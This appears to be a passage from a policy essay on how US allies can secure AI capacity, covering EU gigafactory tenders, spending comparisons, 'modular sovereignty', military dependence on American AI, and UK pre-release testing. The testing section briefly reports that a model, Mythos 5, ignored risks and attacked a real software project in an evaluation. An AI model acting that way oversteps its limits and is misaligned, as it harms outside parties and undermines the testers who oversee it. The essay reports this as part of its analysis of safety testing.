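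The deadline has also slipped. Bids were due on 12 November, but in October the organisers had received none and moved the date to 3 December, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The lack of bids is only weak evidence of a problem, because bidders for large contracts rarely submit three weeks early. The next delay is more revealing because it was meant to give member states time to finish their budget procedures and commit funds. On 5 November the organisers gave bidders for the four smaller sites until 4 February 2027, but left the deadline for the three larger sites at 3 December (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

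Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the postponement very regrettable but said the member states had asked for it. She still hoped projects would start within a year, and noted that 77 had expressed interest when the Commission had expected four or five (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)).

However, interest in a subsidy does not show that there is demand for the product. Participants in the process doubt that enough companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The rules require each site to split its capacity equally between training models and running them, but industry experts estimate that current demand is about 30% for training and 70% for running.

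EU leaders held their first detailed discussion of AI in Dublin in November and agreed to return to it in February 2027. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that "tech sovereignty" would need at least €500 billion and that a financing proposal would follow (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*). Five months after the cut-off, no gigafactory had a contract. The most concrete agreements were letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which would supply the hardware.

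### How large the gap is

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, according to Brookings. The EU's whole gigafactory programme comes to about $35 billion, including private money that nobody has yet promised. At that rate, the five companies would spend as much as the whole programme in about 18 days, and the €1 billion that the EU has available in about 15 hours.

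| Source of AI | Size | State in late 2026 | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to seven sites, with 75,000 or more advanced chips each when complete | Bidding still open | American chips |
| Noetra, Japan | About 27,500 Nvidia processors | Planned, with a major model due around fiscal 2028 | American chips |
| South Korea's national models | Four notable models in the first half of 2026 | Available, but below the best | American chips for much of the training |
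| Chinese open-weight models | Close to the frontier | Available now | Chinese companies for the next version |

Noetra is a Japanese company that develops models for robots and factories, funded by 44 companies and organisations. Its planned computing cluster is only slightly larger than the first phase of one of the smaller European sites, which the Brussels news agency Agence Europe says must start with 25,000 chips. The comparison with American spending is a little unfair, because Noetra is not trying to compete with Anthropic on general-purpose models. But all the processors in its cluster come from Nvidia, and the US government controls their export.

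South Korea has had more success with models. Its science ministry counts eight South Korean models among the world's notable ones in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese. Brookings judges that they are not as good as the best from either country, though the number is striking for the money spent.

A partner may not need a model as good as the leader's to survive a cut-off. Suppose the best American model is worth 1 unit a day to a country. In an 18-day cut-off, the country would lose 18 units if it had no substitute, but only 3.6 if it could switch to a model 80% as good. A national model equal to the best would prevent only that remaining loss of 3.6 units. If the cut-off lasted a year, the country would still lose 73 units with the 80% substitute, and the more expensive national model would look much more sensible. How much a government should build therefore depends mostly on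 how long it expects cut-offs to last.

The cheapest substitutes today are Chinese open-weight models. Once a partner has downloaded one, neither the Chinese nor the US government can easily take it away, although the partner still needs chips to run it. The partner cannot be sure of getting the next version, and many regulators would not let Chinese software control a power grid or hospital. The 80% figure would also be far too optimistic for cyber defence, because an attacker with a better model may need to find only one flaw that the defender has missed.

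### Modular sovereignty and its critics

Brookings calls its answer to this problem "modular sovereignty". Middle powers would accept dependence on others for some layers of AI, which range from minerals and chips to models and applications, but build enough capacity at the most important layers that no single supplier could stop their essential services. They would share resources and work that need scale, such as computing centres, large training runs and testing, while each country kept control over how it used the results.

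The plan concentrates on AI for factories, transport, hospitals and power networks. American companies are less dominant there than in chatbots, while Japan and Germany have decades of industrial experience and data. China is already very strong in robotics and accounted for more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore suggests that partners avoid competing on price and sell to customers who care who controls the system, such as electricity companies and armed forces.

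Public purchasing would supply much of the demand. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1% of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for gigafactories. Governments already have this money in their budgets. But if a European system is worse or more expensive than an American one, the hospitals and railways that have to buy it will get less for their money. Trade rules also limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers.

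Brookings acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. It thinks the plan needs several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. European countries compete over where to put computing centres and whose company should lead, and Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and binding orders from its first customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American providers. The gigafactory programme falls between the two because 18 member states have agreed to buy computing time together, but many have yet to commit the funds.

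Noetra's models would be Japanese, but they would run on American chips, and a modular system fails if one essential module does. This weakness matters less than it appears to, because losing the supply of chips would do harm more slowly than losing access to a hosted model.

| What the leader stops | How soon a partner suffers | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the company's servers | Within hours | Other suppliers and downloaded models |
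| Updates to software the partner already runs | Over weeks or months | Keeping the old version |
| Sales of new chips | Over months or years | Installed chips and stockpiles |

If Washington stopped selling chips to Japan, Noetra could keep using the ones it had, as long as they had no remote lock. It would fall behind, but its customers would not suddenly lose service. Modular sovereignty is therefore a fairly good plan for surviving a repeat of what happened in June, but a poor one for keeping up with American AI over a decade.

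Shamir prefers a mixture of independence and partnership. Anthropic is so short of computing power that it agreed to rent capacity from its competitor xAI for $1.25 billion a month. If Europe hosted more of that capacity, Shamir argues, American companies would have more to lose from a ban on European users. A reader objects in a comment under the article that the June order applied to Anthropic wherever its servers were. The reader is right about Washington's legal power, since Anthropic would have had to obey even if every server had been in France. But Shamir's argument is about Washington's willingness to use that power, and a government might hesitate if doing so would badly hurt its own companies. In June, however, three weeks of disruption to a product with hundreds of millions of users did not deter Washington.

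Some partners would rather build their own frontier developer, which could increase the danger by adding another competitor to the race. Britain's £500 million fund is too small to build one, since a single large training run may soon cost more than that.

### Armed forces that share American software

Armies that fight together need to exchange data quickly, so allied forces have a strong reason to use AI that works with American systems. NATO, for example, uses Maven, an intelligence system from the American company Palantir. Ariga argues that an ally that adopts such systems also ties itself to American update schedules, technical standards and testing methods. The US government encourages adoption through a programme, created in 2025, to export complete packages of American AI, from data centres to applications.

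European operators of the F-35 worry that the United States could in effect ground their aircraft by withholding software updates. The comparison with AI is useful but inexact. The ally would still have its F-35s, which would lose value gradually as their software went out of date, whereas a model on an American company's servers can become unavailable in an evening, as Fable 5 did. A model installed on the ally's own computers would be more like the jet. AI also has more suppliers, and an army can replace a program that summarises reports far more cheaply than a fleet of fighters. Replacement becomes much harder once the AI is part of a shared system for choosing targets, because the ally would have to rebuild its links with everyone else who uses the system.

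The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 creates a different difficulty for allies because it puts speed ahead of checks that many of them have promised to make. According to Ariga, the Pentagon aims for an "AI-first" force and has told the armed services to put frontier models into use within 30 days of public release. It also accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its operators intend.

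Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea endorsed thorough testing and risk assessment in the A Coruña document a few weeks later. Suppose one of them takes six months to test a military model, and the developer releases a new version every 12 weeks, the interval between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The ally would approve the first version in week 26. American forces would have been using the second version since about week 16 and would move to the third by week 28. The ally would never catch up unless it tested faster or the Americans slowed down.

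The strategy binds only American forces, so it doesn't require allies to break their commitments. An ally could keep an older, tested version for its own decisions and accept that some shared functions would work less well. It could use American systems for logistics but not for targeting. Or it could accept American test results in place of its own, which would be easiest in a crisis but hardest to reconcile with the promises it made in Spain. Delaying updates also carries a safety risk, because new versions often fix known flaws.

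An ally's officers may also act on output from a system their own government never approved. In a joint headquarters, a German or Japanese commander could receive a list of possible targets from a three-week-old American model. The commander could insist that a person check each target, but would have little way of knowing what kinds of mistakes the model made.

Allies can no longer rely on suppliers' own restrictions to fill this gap. According to Chatham House, a directive on 5 June required American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. Companies that want Pentagon business therefore have a reason to drop such restrictions, and allies that buy the same military products may get them without the safeguards. Allies would do best to write their own testing requirements into contracts before they install a system, because they will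 have much less bargaining power afterwards.

### Testing and defence without consent

Britain has the strongest public testing institute among the partners, so its experience shows how far testing depends on American goodwill.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What Britain's institute got |
|---|---|---|
| April | Early version of Mythos | Access, and it published an evaluation |
| June | Fable 5 | A chance to test the safeguards before release |
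| July | Mythos 5 | Access after the ban ended |
| Around the start of September | GPT-6 Astra | Access before release |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | No access before release |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | No access before release, according to reports |

In April the institute found that the early Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes the July test, which showed that Mythos 5 would attack a real software project. Both findings were useful well beyond Britain.

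Anthropic did not explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that the next launch would show whether this was an exception. Three weeks later, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which cites Politico. An American official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". But the institute had early access to GPT-6 Astra, so the policy was either new or loosely applied.

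The request was for a delay, not a permanent ban, but timing matters. Under a voluntary framework, American agencies can have a model for up to 30 days before its release. If partners have to wait until the agencies finish testing, and the company then releases the model immediately, the partners have no time to warn anyone before the public can use it.

Partners can test some models without permission. Once a model is on general sale, an institute can buy access to it, but only with its safeguards on and without the developer's help. It cannot buy access to restricted models such as Mythos. It can study open-weight models as closely as it likes. These are only months behind the frontier, so an institute that had nothing else would still learn what advanced AI can do, but it would lose most of the early warning that makes its work valuable.

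Compulsory testing would not remove Washington's veto. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that governments should require tests because an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". But if Britain demanded a test that the White House had forbidden, the company would probably delay its British launch, leaving British users without the model. Partners can make a stronger case by pointing to what they offer the United States. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. If so, the United States loses information about its own companies' models when it shuts the British out. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency that could work towards mutual recognition of tests with allies, which would make the allies' role less dependent on political shifts in Washington.

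Partners depend less on consent for defence than for testing. Glasswing's members include large American technology companies whose software runs all over the world. When they use Mythos to find and repair a flaw, a hospital in Portugal benefits as soon as it installs the update. But American companies have little reason to examine software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or the controls of an old power station. Partners can search these systems with models that anyone can buy or download. They did not need Fable 5 to find flaws like those in Amazon's report, but they would miss flaws that only the best models can find. Many organisations are also slow to install existing repairs, and a government can pay for more engineers to do that without Washington's consent.
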